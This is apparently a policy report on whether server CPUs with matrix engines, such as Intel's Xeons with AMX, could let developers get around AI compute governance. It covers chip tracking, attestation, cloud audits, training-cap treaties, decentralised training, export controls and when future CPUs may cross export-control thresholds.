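Tracking would take years to cover most processors because servers stay in use for a long time. If every AMX processor sold from December 2027 had a tracking function, sales stayed at about 11 million a year and servers lasted six years, untracked AMX processors in use would outnumber tracked ones until late 2030. Intel might be able to add some functions to older chips through firmware, but owners would have to install the update, and many would have no reason to.

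Resale makes a registry harder to maintain. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors of AI chips that supply a much more scattered network of resellers, and they consider it infeasible to follow the paperwork for every chip. CPUs pass through similar channels in greater numbers, and many are sold again in used servers. Most server CPUs also sit in sockets, so a dealer can move one to another machine. Xeons have a unique identification number that software can read if the owner enables it. This would help a registry, but someone would still have to report each sale.

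A government willing to spend the money and effort could probably solve many of these problems. A more basic difficulty is that a CPU's location rarely shows whether anyone has broken a rule. An H100 in China is suspicious because it needed a licence to get there, but a mid-range Xeon is normally legal there unless its user is a military body, a listed company or a supercomputing centre. To enforce those restrictions, a regulator needs to know who uses the processor and how many other processors work alongside it.

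A location check accurate to within 20 miles narrows a chip's position to an area of about 1,260 square miles, twice the size of Greater London. Such checks could confirm that 40,000 Xeons are in the same city, but not whether they form one supercomputer or belong to hundreds of unrelated companies. An on-site auditor could tell the difference, but would first need a reason to choose that building.

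Usage reporting would be more informative. Recent Xeons have a hardware counter for the cycles in which the AMX unit is busy, so software can measure matrix work without reading anyone's data. High readings on thousands of connected processors for weeks would be a reasonable sign of AI training, but not proof, because researchers also use AMX to emulate high-precision arithmetic for simulations. Generating text for one user at a time hardly needs AMX, so a server could run a chatbot all day and show little matrix activity.

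### Privacy and commercial objections

A reporting function in a CPU raises more serious privacy concerns than one in a GPU, because the CPU runs the operating system and handles data such as passwords, patient records and payments. Even a counter that reports only totals could reveal when a company is busy or what kind of work it does.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a related objection, that built-in tracking could give attackers a new way into AI chips. Huizenga's text addresses this risk by ruling out mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a product's security. The possible damage is greater for CPUs, because a flaw in a function present in every Xeon would affect hospitals, banks and governments that have nothing to do with AI.

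Foreign customers might also refuse to buy such processors. In 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body, accused Intel of selling products with security flaws and backdoors and called for an official review. A tracking function required by the US government would strengthen that argument in China, which supplied about a quarter of Intel's revenue. Buyers could switch to Chinese CPUs, which the United States would be even less able to monitor.

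The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expected the Chip Security Act's cost to private companies to stay below the threshold at which federal law treats a mandate as expensive. That estimate applies to AI chips, which are few and costly. If a check added $20 per chip, it would barely change the price of a GPU worth tens of thousands of dollars, but it would cost $214 million a year across 10.7 million AMX processors.

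### What Xeons can already prove

Intel could build on two attestation systems that recent Xeons already have. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a program in an isolated area of memory called an enclave. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect an entire virtual machine, the software-defined computer that a cloud customer rents. In both, the processor measures the protected software and produces a signed report that a remote customer can check against Intel's certificates. Banks and hospitals use such systems to run sensitive work on machines they don't own.

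These functions could provide several parts of a monitoring scheme. An enclave could hold a private key and answer a landmark server's timed signal. A TDX report lists the processor features that a virtual machine may use, including AMX. A cloud company could use the report to prove that a customer's virtual machine runs an approved program, or that it has no access to the matrix engine.

But attestation covers only the software that an owner chooses to run inside SGX or TDX. The same processor can run other programs outside them, and the attestation report contains nothing about those programs. Proving that a Xeon isn't training a model would require a record of everything it runs, and Intel didn't build either system to produce one.

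The two systems also have to resist different opponents. A cloud customer uses TDX to keep secrets from an operator who might snoop, whereas a regulator would rely on the owner's hardware to report the owner's violations. In 2025 several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections. An owner has unlimited physical access, and Intel doesn't design SGX and TDX to withstand every physical attack.

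Intel's On Demand programme, launched with the fourth-generation Xeon, let customers pay to activate certain CPU features after buying the processor. AMX, Intel's matrix engine, was not one of them, but a similar system could in principle require a licence for it and leave the rest of the chip running. This would be far less drastic than disabling an entire server, such as one used by a hospital.

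### What cloud operators know

Cloud operators already have much of the information a regulator would want about rented CPUs. They know who pays for each account, which processors that customer rents, for how long, and how many run at once. They can usually measure processor use and network traffic too, although TDX is designed to hide the contents of a customer's machine.

Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers, and rate such audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive. They also suggest comparing a customer's declared purpose with its actual line of business. Both methods would work for CPUs without any change to the chip. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres sets a limit of 12 million TPP, which equals about 9,150 mid-range Xeons, or some 290,000 cores. Few customers rent that many at once, so a cloud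 company could review those customers individually and skip the rest.

This would be much cheaper than tracking every processor and would concentrate on large users, whose work matters most. It would miss organisations that run their own servers and cloud companies beyond the reach of American law. A customer might also rent 290,000 cores for an ordinary purpose, such as weather forecasting or film rendering, so the operator would still have to ask what the machines were for.

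### Jintide

The Chinese chip designer Montage Technology already sells Xeons with extra monitoring, but for a different purpose. In 2016, Montage and Tsinghua University made a deal with Intel that lets Montage repackage Xeons with added security functions for the Chinese market, where it sells them as Jintide. According to Tom's Hardware, the sixth-generation C6P series is based on the performance-core Xeon 6 and adds data encryption and "surveillance features". The likely customers are in government, healthcare and finance.

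The original design, which Tsinghua researchers described in 2019 at the industry conference Hot Chips, was mainly meant to check the processor itself. Additional chips record the Xeon's communication with memory and other devices, and a separate processor in the same package checks the record for behaviour that doesn't follow from the Xeon's instructions. This lets a Chinese customer look for hidden functions or backdoors in a foreign CPU while it runs. The C6P series may work differently; the launch coverage doesn't describe its tracking functions.

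Montage and its customers seem to control the added functions. Intel supplies the underlying silicon, but there is no public sign that Intel or the US government receives monitoring data. Jintide shows that a company can add monitoring to an existing server CPU without redesigning its cores, but not that the United States could use such a system to supervise Chinese buyers, because the Chinese side adds the functions and decides what they report.

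The C6P series, which has 8 to 86 cores, probably includes AMX, since Montage uses the same silicon as Intel's Xeon 6500 and 6700 models. The 86-core C6787P corresponds to the Xeon 6787P, which stays below a TPP of 4,800 even at its all-core turbo. Montage has not adopted the larger silicon used in the 128-core Xeon 6980P, the model most likely to need a full licence. The reason could be export rules, price or limited demand.

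If the US government required a tracking function in Xeons, it would also be in Montage's Jintide processors unless Intel made a separate version. Montage's customers would then have an American reporting system in the same package as a Chinese monitoring system originally designed to detect unexplained behaviour by Intel.

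## Whether scattered CPU compute could undermine compute governance

Server CPUs could defeat a policy that governs AI through chips only if five things are true:

1. The installed CPUs have a lot of capacity compared with the AI chips that the policy controls.
2. A developer can buy or rent enough of them without anyone noticing.
3. The CPUs can work together on the task.
4. The developer can bear the cost.
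5. The policy counts only AI chips.

Whether scattered CPUs could undermine compute governance depends on the policy's aim. If a policy aims to keep a country from training the most capable models, CPUs are a poor way around it, because AI chips do the same work for a fraction of the cost and still reach the country. CPUs could weaken a treaty that caps training compute at a low level. They also make it nearly impossible to stop people from running models whose weights are public, though few policies attempt that.

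The AMX fleet has about 6 percent of the peak arithmetic of the world's AI chips, which is too little to change who leads in AI. It would matter much more if a treaty put every AI chip under supervision, because CPUs, with their 2.5 million H100-equivalents, would then make up most of the unsupervised data-centre compute.

### A training run of 10^26 operations

California's SB 53 regulates developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. To finish a run of that size in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a developer needs a sustained speed of:

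10^26 ÷ 8.64 million = 1.16 × 10^19 operations per second

A 32-core Xeon running at 30 percent of its BF16 peak contributes 24.6 TFLOPS, so the run needs about 470,000 of them. An H100 at 40 percent of its peak contributes 396 TFLOPS, so the run would need about 29,000.

Thirty percent efficiency is a generous assumption for CPUs. LineShine, which has a much faster network than ordinary servers, reached 15.7 percent. At that efficiency, the developer would need about 900,000 Xeons.

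Smaller runs need proportionally fewer processors. The two lowest levels in the table are limits from a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI.

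| Operations | Rule or proposal at this level | 32-core Xeons for 100 days | Power for the Xeons | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 470,000 | 190 MW | 29,000 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 47,000 | 19 MW | 2,900 |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ban on larger training runs | 4,700 | 1.9 MW | 290 |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: ban on larger changes to existing models | 470 | 0.19 MW | 29 |

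The power figures assume that each Xeon draws 250 watts and that its share of memory, fans and cooling adds 150. The 29,000 H100s would draw about 37 megawatts, a fifth as much as the Xeons. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 100 days of electricity would cost about $45 million for the Xeons and $9 million for the H100s.

Rent makes a bigger difference. The run takes 1.13 billion hours on 32-core Xeons or 70 million hours on H100s, so a Xeon has to rent for less than a sixteenth as much as an H100 to be competitive. In 2025 an H100 rented for very roughly $2.50 an hour, and 32 Xeon cores rented for between $1 at a discount and $3 at list price. At those prices, the H100s would cost about $180 million and the Xeons $1.1 billion to $3.4 billion, or 6 to 19 times as much. The 2026 shortage has probably raised CPU rents.

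Buying the hardware doesn't help much. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, prices an H100 at $25,000, or roughly twice that with its server and networking. The 29,000 H100s would then cost about $1.5 billion. For the Xeons to cost no more, each two-socket server, including memory and a fast network, would have to cost less than about $6,300. The two processors alone could cost most of that.

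A CPU run of this size would also be hard to keep secret. An order for 470,000 processors would take more than 4 percent of Intel's estimated output of AMX processors for 2026, and a cloud company would notice a customer who rented that many. If all the machines were in one place, the site would need nearly as much power as OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, which drew 240 megawatts when Epoch AI published *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. However, the site would look like any other large cloud data centre from outside.

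A run of 10^24 operations on server CPUs would not attract attention. It would need 4,700 processors, which many companies own, and draw 1.9 megawatts, an ordinary load for a mid-sized data centre. Renting the processors for 100 days would cost $11 million to $34 million, compared with less than $2 million for the same run on H100s. A developer would pay that premium only if it couldn't get AI chips or feared being noticed using them.

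### Training over slow links

Scattered CPUs would have to train together over slow connections, but conventional training needs fast ones. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips have to update one another several times per second as the weights change.

Researchers have found ways for processors to communicate less often during training. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each group of processors trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes and continue from the result. With compression, this can reduce traffic enough for an ordinary internet connection to carry it.

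By mid-2025, start-ups had used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The largest published DiLoCo-based run since then produced Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72.7 billion parameters, and took 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The processors spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, so the slow links slowed training only slightly, and the model matched Llama 2 70B, a leading open model of 2023. Training Covenant-72B took 16 times as many operations as training Fugaku-LLM, but only about 0.5 percent of 10^26.

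Rahman estimates that a determined developer could exceed every current or proposed training threshold using scattered hardware that falls below every registration limit. Rahman puts the cost at $1.6 million for 10^24 operations and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The lower estimate is much better supported, because Covenant-72B's training has already reached half of 10^24 operations. Rahman extrapolates the higher one from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and acknowledges that the uncertainty is large at that scale.

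Rahman's comparison covers only AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Huawei. The same task would be harder with CPUs, mainly because each one has much less computing power. A standard server with eight H100s has as much peak arithmetic throughput as 97 mid-range Xeons, which fill 48 servers. The eight GPUs exchange data over very fast links inside one box, but the CPU servers would have to use the building's network. DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites but doesn't remove this traffic within each site.

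The developer could avoid the problem by letting each CPU server train its own copy of the model, but this would create far too many copies. A two-socket Xeon server running at 30 percent of its peak would need about 310 years to perform Covenant-72B's operations, so finishing in 100 days would take about 1,130 servers. Combining copies that have learned from different text also wastes compute. Rahman estimates this loss at 10 to 85 percent for most of the runs he models.

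CPUs have two advantages in scattered training, but neither makes up for their slower arithmetic. The first is memory. Training a 73-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 terabytes, which would fill 15 H100s but only slightly exceeds the memory of one well-equipped server. The second is that slow processors take longer over each step, so they send less data per hour. CPUs could more realistically be added to a run that mostly uses AI chips, since recent methods allow different kinds of chip to train together. At the efficiencies in the 10^26 example, 16 Xeons would contribute as much as one H100.

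Microsoft and Google are also connecting gigawatt-scale data centres, partly because it is difficult to get 10 gigawatts of power in one location, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). These sites are among the most visible in the industry. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that people in policy debates often confuse training across such sites with training on volunteers' computers. Success with a few huge, well-connected sites is therefore weak evidence that training would work across thousands of scattered servers.

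### Denying a country frontier training

Export controls on China are the main example of this aim, and several of the premises hold. If China has a fifth of the world's AMX processors, it has about 6 million, and the 10^26 example would need only 8 percent of them. Civilians can buy mid-range Xeons legally, so they don't need to hide. LineShine shows that Chinese engineers can train one model on tens of thousands of CPUs, at least briefly.

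CPUs would still add little to the AI compute China already has. Its stock of AI chips is equivalent to about 3.9 million H100s, and the 29,000 H100s in the example would be less than 1 percent of that. The controls limit how many training runs of that size Chinese companies can do, how much larger the runs can get, and how many users the finished models can serve, but they don't prevent a single run of that size. To increase China's AI compute by a tenth, buyers would need 4.7 million more 32-core Xeons, or 44 percent of Intel's AMX output for 2026.

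Smuggled AI chips are a much better alternative to CPUs. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) traces three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart 2026) cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $25,000 each, that would buy 120,000 H100s. Matching their peak arithmetic would take about 1.4 million mid-range Xeons. This comparison is rough because smugglers charge more than list price and also carry newer chips, but the markup would have to be enormous for CPUs to be cheaper.

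Kryś and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about decentralised training in general. It makes compute harder to see, but they think export controls remain relevant. A developer still has to obtain the scattered hardware, and needs more of it because the method is less efficient.

CPUs could become more important if the United States stopped chip smuggling and China's own chip production failed to grow. Even then, they would be an expensive fallback that left Chinese developers well behind. Export controls can succeed by slowing the other side down and raising its costs, so a loophole of this size doesn't make them fail.

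### Enforcing a training cap

A training cap is easier to undermine, because a single violation may be enough to defeat its purpose. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superhuman AI, and their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. These limits apply whatever hardware a developer uses, so a large run on CPUs would clearly break the agreement, but it would be hard to find.

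To make violations visible, Scher and colleagues would require countries to place every large cluster in a declared facility, where inspectors can check what it is doing. A cluster is large if its capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,824 TFLOPS. Even with this numerical threshold, it is not entirely clear whether server CPUs count.

The draft defines AI chips as chips designed mainly for AI, but the term may also include other hardware that can be repurposed effectively. In their notes, the drafters say that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. They therefore rely on total capacity and would monitor any cluster that exceeds the limit and could be configured to train or run AI models.

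On that reading, 194 mid-range Xeons would exceed the limit. They would fill 97 two-socket servers, or about two and a half racks. The definition treats chips in the same place as a cluster even if they are working on unrelated jobs, so it would cover the server rooms of many banks, universities and hospitals. Dividing all 30 million AMX processors into groups just above the limit would produce about 155,000 groups. The true number of covered sites would be much lower, because cloud companies keep many processors together.

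Other provisions suggest that the drafters didn't have ordinary servers in mind. They justify the limit by noting that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 and that individuals rarely own so many. They also ask countries to avoid placing AI chips alongside unrelated non-AI hardware, which would make little sense if most servers were AI hardware. Member countries could trade non-AI chips freely with one another, with tracking required only for sales to outsiders. A Xeon would therefore be tracked from the factory onwards if it counted as an AI chip, and hardly tracked at all within the treaty area if it didn't. The drafters leave the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex that they haven't written.

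The draft also covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Ordinary server memory presumably doesn't count, since otherwise two well-equipped servers would reach the limit. Rahman recommends applying the limit to high-bandwidth memory, which a few CPUs also have. Forty of Fugaku's A64FX processors would reach the memory limit, but reaching the arithmetic limit would take about 1,170.

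A limit based on nominal capacity is stricter on CPUs than on GPUs. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s because such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed. Xeons of the same nominal capacity, running in BF16 at 30 percent of peak, would need almost seven years. A limit of about 645 CPUs, or 320 servers, would keep the two-year margin and exempt many small server rooms.

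Leaving CPUs out altogether would be riskier. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The 4,700 Xeons that could reach 10^24 operations in 100 days have a nominal capacity of about 390 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could find the building easily enough, but they would have to examine the work running inside to distinguish it from the many others like it.

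Enforcement can rely on whistleblowers as well as on counting chips. Rahman favours rewarding them, partly because a scattered operation needs many people to install and maintain its equipment, and any of them could report it. A CPU operation would involve even more machines, so rewards should work at least as well for CPUs. They would work less well where the machines were already in place and their operators were used to running large jobs for unnamed customers.

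Later proposals mostly concern leading AI companies and pay less attention to hardware definitions. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how much compute they use for research, safety and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that a company could evade almost any limit on the inputs to AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. That concern applies to CPUs in principle.

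*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sketches how a company's compute accounts might look. It measures compute in GPU-hours, and its sample entries list GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips but no server CPUs. Leaving out CPUs would probably do little harm, because even 200,000 mid-range AMX processors would equal less than 2 percent of the capacity available to Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. The paper estimates that its strictest auditing would leave a larger error, about 6 percent.

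Some proposals avoid the problem because they measure the model instead of the chips. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A company would commit not to pass each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), discusses the advantages and drawbacks. Switching to CPUs wouldn't let a company get around such a limit. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn many of their practical skills, and the limits wouldn't restrain developers who don't take part.

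### Running released models

CPUs do best at inference with models that anyone can download, because each server can work on its own.

Renting CPUs for this is expensive when there are many users. At the MLPerf speeds for Llama 3.1 8B and the rents used in the training example, the comparison is:

| | Tokens per hour | Rent per hour | Tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 20.8 million | $2.50 | 8.3 million |
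| Two 86-core Xeons, discounted | 2.8 million | $5.40 | 520,000 |
| Two 86-core Xeons, list price | 2.8 million | $16 | 170,000 |

The H100 gives 16 to 48 times as many tokens per dollar as the Xeon, but the gap depends heavily on the workload and the price. In the small batches that Chrapek and colleagues tested, the Xeon could be cheaper.

An organisation that already owns idle servers pays for little more than electricity to run them. At the measured speed, the two Xeons produce about 4 million tokens per kilowatt-hour, or 40 million per dollar at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is nearly five times what a dollar of rented H100 time produces.

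Spare server capacity remains cheaper than rented H100s at a large scale. A company with 100,000 mid-range servers could use its spare capacity to do the inference work of at least 2,500 H100s, or about 14 million tokens per second with this model. The processors would use about 13 megawatts, which costs $1,300 an hour, while renting 2,500 H100s would cost $6,250 an hour. Even if memory, fans and cooling doubled the electricity bill, the spare capacity would still be cheaper. This comparison ignores the cost of slowing down the company's other work.

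All five premises can hold for this aim: the capacity exists, nobody needs to buy anything, the servers can work separately, the owner can afford it, and chip rules don't apply to most of the processors. But hardly any policy depends on preventing this. Scher and colleagues, who propose some of the strictest limits on AI, accept that governments can't feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public. In their draft, they try only to prevent large changes to those models, through the limit of 10^23 operations. At 30 percent of peak, 470 mid-range Xeons could reach that limit in 100 days, so CPUs could be used to get around this provision more easily than the ban on new training runs.

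Export controls also restrict inference, which limits how widely a country can use AI. If Chinese owners devoted all the idle capacity of their AMX processors to inference, they might get the output of 75,000 to 120,000 H100s. That is comparable to the estimated trade through Malaysia, but it would require thousands of owners to turn over their spare servers. Chinese cloud companies could supply a small part of this capacity on their own.

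### Whether chips not made for AI matter

The main argument that scattered CPU compute could undermine compute governance comes from Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites as the strongest sceptic of compute governance. He calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it as a general capability would require control over all distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. The paper takes this objection seriously and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

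*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents a similar outcome more hopefully. It describes decentralised training as a direct attack on the concentration of compute, because networks of small participants could train capable models outside large data centres. This depends on dividing training into pieces that consumer hardware can handle, which nobody has yet done at the scale of a leading model.

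Most policymakers have taken the opposite view, treating other chips as negligible. Congress excluded CPUs from the Chip Security Act, and Sastry and colleagues advised regulators to leave non-AI compute alone. The cost figures support this view for large runs. A policy can be effective without controlling every computer if the ones it misses are too slow or expensive for the forbidden task, and server CPUs fit that description at 10^26 operations.

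Mueller's argument is stronger at 10^24, where an ordinary data centre has enough processors and the premium is a few tens of millions of dollars at most. Whether CPUs matter to a treaty therefore depends mainly on how much compute a dangerous model needs, and that amount is falling.

### Falling compute needs

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and after two years the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower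 estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the fall in AI prices, which have fallen six times as fast as the price of computing. Most of the fall seems to come from better models and software or from lower profit margins. Better models also help people who run them on CPUs. If H100s give 16 times as many tokens per dollar as CPUs, a 13-fold annual fall in prices would offset that difference in about 13 months, and a 4.7-fold annual fall would offset it in about 21. Someone who can only rent CPUs could therefore afford roughly what an H100 user could afford one to two years earlier.

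These are prices for using a model, so they don't show that training needs have fallen 13-fold a year. For training, Rahman uses an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 470,000 Xeons to train today would take about 52,000 in two years and 5,800 in four. A treaty that restricted AI research would slow this progress. Rahman assumes efficiency would then improve by 50 percent a year, which would leave the requirement at about 93,000 Xeons after four years.

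Better algorithms would weaken a training cap much more than export controls. They help owners of AI chips just as much, so a country that relied on CPUs would stay behind. A cap is meant to prevent anyone from developing certain capabilities, and it fails once someone can develop them with less compute than the threshold. Scher and colleagues would respond by lowering the threshold, but more ordinary data centres would then have enough compute to reach it.

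Leading models may already need less compute than outsiders thought. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes a similar statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who adds that many took far less. A model that took 2 × 10^25 operations would need 94,000 mid-range Xeons for 100 days. That is still a very large number of CPUs, but a big cloud company could have them.

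Developing a model takes a lot of compute for experiments, in addition to the final training run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic's methods are secret, so a CPU operator without them would need more compute than Anthropic did.

That protection would disappear under *Plan A*, the strategy that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends. The plan would make all AI research public while delaying superhuman AI until 2040. In *backslashN's Shortform*, an online discussion of the Anthropic figures, backslashN (2026) recalls the reasoning that publishing research is safe if inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use it. If using the research takes less compute, inspectors must monitor more clusters, and small unmonitored ones become dangerous sooner.

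Vladimir Nesov replies in the same discussion that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so the strongest ones may have taken more. He suggests that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.0, which Anthropic released in June 2026, would still need about 10^26 operations even with the latest methods. If he is right, such a model is well beyond what anyone could train unnoticed on CPUs today. If the requirement fell to a third each year, it would reach 10^24 operations in a little over four years. 4,700 mid-range Xeons could perform that many in 100 days.

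## Whether faster CPUs will come under AI chip controls

Intel's largest server CPU will exceed the strictest AI chip threshold at any realistic clock speed from the second half of 2027, when the 256-core Diamond Rapids is due. AMD's could follow around 2028. The average server CPU with a matrix engine probably won't exceed the threshold before about 2031. Intel will need export licences for its largest chips only if ECCN 3A090 covers CPUs. BIS has been able to leave that question open partly because, for chips before Diamond Rapids, exceeding the threshold depends on which clock speed counts.

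### Growth since 2021

A chip's TPP rises with its number of cores, its clock speed and the operations each core performs per cycle. The table gives the fastest general-purpose Xeon of each generation, starting with Ice Lake, the last generation without AMX.

| Generation | Top model | Cores | Base / all-core turbo | INT8 operations per core per cycle | TPP at base | TPP at all-core turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
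| Ice Lake, 2021 | 8380 | 40 | 2.3 / 3.0 GHz | 256 | 188 | 246 |
| Sapphire Rapids, early 2023 | 8490H | 60 | 1.9 / 2.9 GHz | 2,048 | 1,868 | 2,851 |
| Emerald Rapids, late 2023 | 8592+ | 64 | 1.9 / 2.9 GHz | 2,048 | 1,992 | 3,041 |
| Granite Rapids, 2024 | 6980P | 128 | 2.0 / 3.2 GHz (turbo assumed) | 2,048 | 4,194 | 6,711 |

At base clock, the score rose tenfold from Ice Lake to Sapphire Rapids. AMX multiplied it by eight and the extra cores by 1.5, while the lower clock reduced it by about a sixth. From Sapphire Rapids to Granite Rapids, the score rose 2.2-fold, with a factor of 2.13 from added cores and 1.05 from a faster clock. Operations per cycle per core didn't change. AMX gave a one-time increase, and Intel has since raised its scores almost entirely by adding cores.

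### Diamond Rapids

Intel (2026) has announced that Diamond Rapids will have up to 256 cores, 16 memory channels and an "enhanced" AMX. The 256-core model seems to be a late addition. In June, Kechichian promised only 50 percent more cores, which would be 192, and ServeTheHome's *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) suggests that Intel changed its plans to match AMD. ServeTheHome expects the chip in the second half of 2027.

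Intel hasn't published clock speeds or the new AMX rate. If each core keeps today's rate, the 256-core model would score 4,194 per gigahertz and pass 4,800 at about 1.14 GHz. Every top model in the table has a base clock of at least 1.9 GHz. At 2.0 GHz, the 256-core model would score 8,389, about half the score of an H100. Even a 192-core version would pass 4,800 at about 1.53 GHz.

The enhancements to AMX would raise the TPP score only if they let the unit perform more operations per cycle, and Intel hasn't said whether they will. TechSpot's *Intel Diamond Rapids server CPU with up to 192 cores* (2025) reports support for FP8 and TF32, a shortened version of the 32-bit format. New formats don't raise TPP by themselves, since an FP8 number is as long as an INT8 number.

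Tom's Hardware's *Intel's upcoming Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' server CPUs reportedly delayed to 2027* (2026) describes a less certain leak, according to which a larger, 512-core version will follow a few months after launch. If its cores have full AMX units and run at 2.0 GHz, it would score 16,777, slightly more than an H100.

### AMD, Nvidia and Arm

AMD's current chips show how much a processor's score depends on the matrix engine. The EPYC 9996, the largest Venice processor, also has 256 cores, with a base clock of 2.55 GHz and a boost of up to 4.1 GHz, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Launches With Up to 256 Zen 6 Cores*. If its vector units keep the previous generation's peak rate, it scores 1,337 at base clock and 2,150 at maximum boost. Even at the higher score, 3A090.b would cover it only if its logic dies totalled about 670 square millimetres or less, and a 256-core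 processor almost certainly has more silicon than that.

This will change if AMD adopts the AI Compute Extensions (ACE), a matrix instruction set that AMD and Intel have defined together for x86 processors. HWCooling notes that ACE isn't compatible with AMX and that most of the specification's authors work for AMD. One ACE instruction takes two 512-bit vector registers, each holding a 16 × 4 block of 8-bit numbers, and adds their product to a 16 × 16 tile. That is 16 × 16 × 4 = 1,024 multiply-adds, or 2,048 operations. A core that finished one ACE instruction every cycle would match AMX in operations per cycle.

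ACE doesn't require hardware that fast. According to XPU.pub, a chip can process the tile one row at a time using the multipliers already in its vector units. A 256-core processor at 2.55 GHz could therefore support ACE and score anywhere from 1,337, the same as Venice, to 10,696.

XPU.pub doubts that a full set of multipliers would be worth the space, because programs have to move results out of the tile row by row. These moves take up a smaller share of the time in large multiplications. If each row of the first matrix has 4,096 numbers, the program runs 1,024 ACE instructions on a tile before moving its 16 rows out. AMD therefore has a technical reason to build the fast version, although the slow one would avoid export licences.

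No company has announced a processor with ACE. HWCooling expects it in AMD's Zen 7 core, possibly in 2028, and says Intel's schedule is unclear. AMD engineer Gopalasubramanian has started on the software with *Add ACE v1 (AI Compute Extensions) support* (2026), which contains code for the widely used LLVM compiler. Companies often publish compiler support well before a chip, so the code fits a 2028 launch but doesn't confirm one.

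AMD wants ACE in everything from laptops to servers. Most personal computers would keep their exemption from 3A090, but a 96-core workstation chip with full-speed ACE would score 6,291 at 4 GHz, above the 4,800 at which the exemption ends.

Nvidia's Vera has 88 cores with six 128-bit vector units each. If every unit can start one matrix instruction per cycle, Vera scores 270 per gigahertz and would have to run at 5.9 GHz to reach even the lowest threshold of 1,600. Arm server chips without SME are in a similar position. A 192-core Arm processor at 2.8 GHz would score about 1,100 with ordinary vector units, but about 8,800 if every core had an SME unit as fast as those in the LX2, the processor in China's LineShine supercomputer. No large cloud company outside China seems to have announced such a chip.

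| Processor | What is known | Clock used | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond Rapids, 256 cores | Cores and AMX announced; rate and clock inferred | 2.0 GHz | 8,389 |
| Diamond Rapids, 512 cores | Leak only | 2.0 GHz | 16,777 |
| EPYC 9996 (Venice), 256 cores | On sale; vector rate inferred | 2.55 GHz (base) | 1,337 |
| AMD chip with ACE, 256 cores | Hypothetical, perhaps 2028 | 2.55 GHz | 1,337 to 10,696 |
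| Nvidia Vera, 88 cores | Announced; clock inferred | 3.5 GHz | 946 |
| Arm chip with SME in every core, 192 cores | Hypothetical | 2.8 GHz | 8,808 |

### When a server CPU passes 4,800

When mainstream server CPUs pass the threshold depends on which clock speed is used and on what counts as mainstream. At the all-core turbo speed, Intel's 6980P probably passed it at launch in 2024. At the base clock, Diamond Rapids will probably be the first widely sold CPU to pass, in late 2027. Intel could then no longer keep its flagship out of 3A090.a by using the base clock. It would have to argue that CPUs are exempt, apply for licences or sell a slower version.

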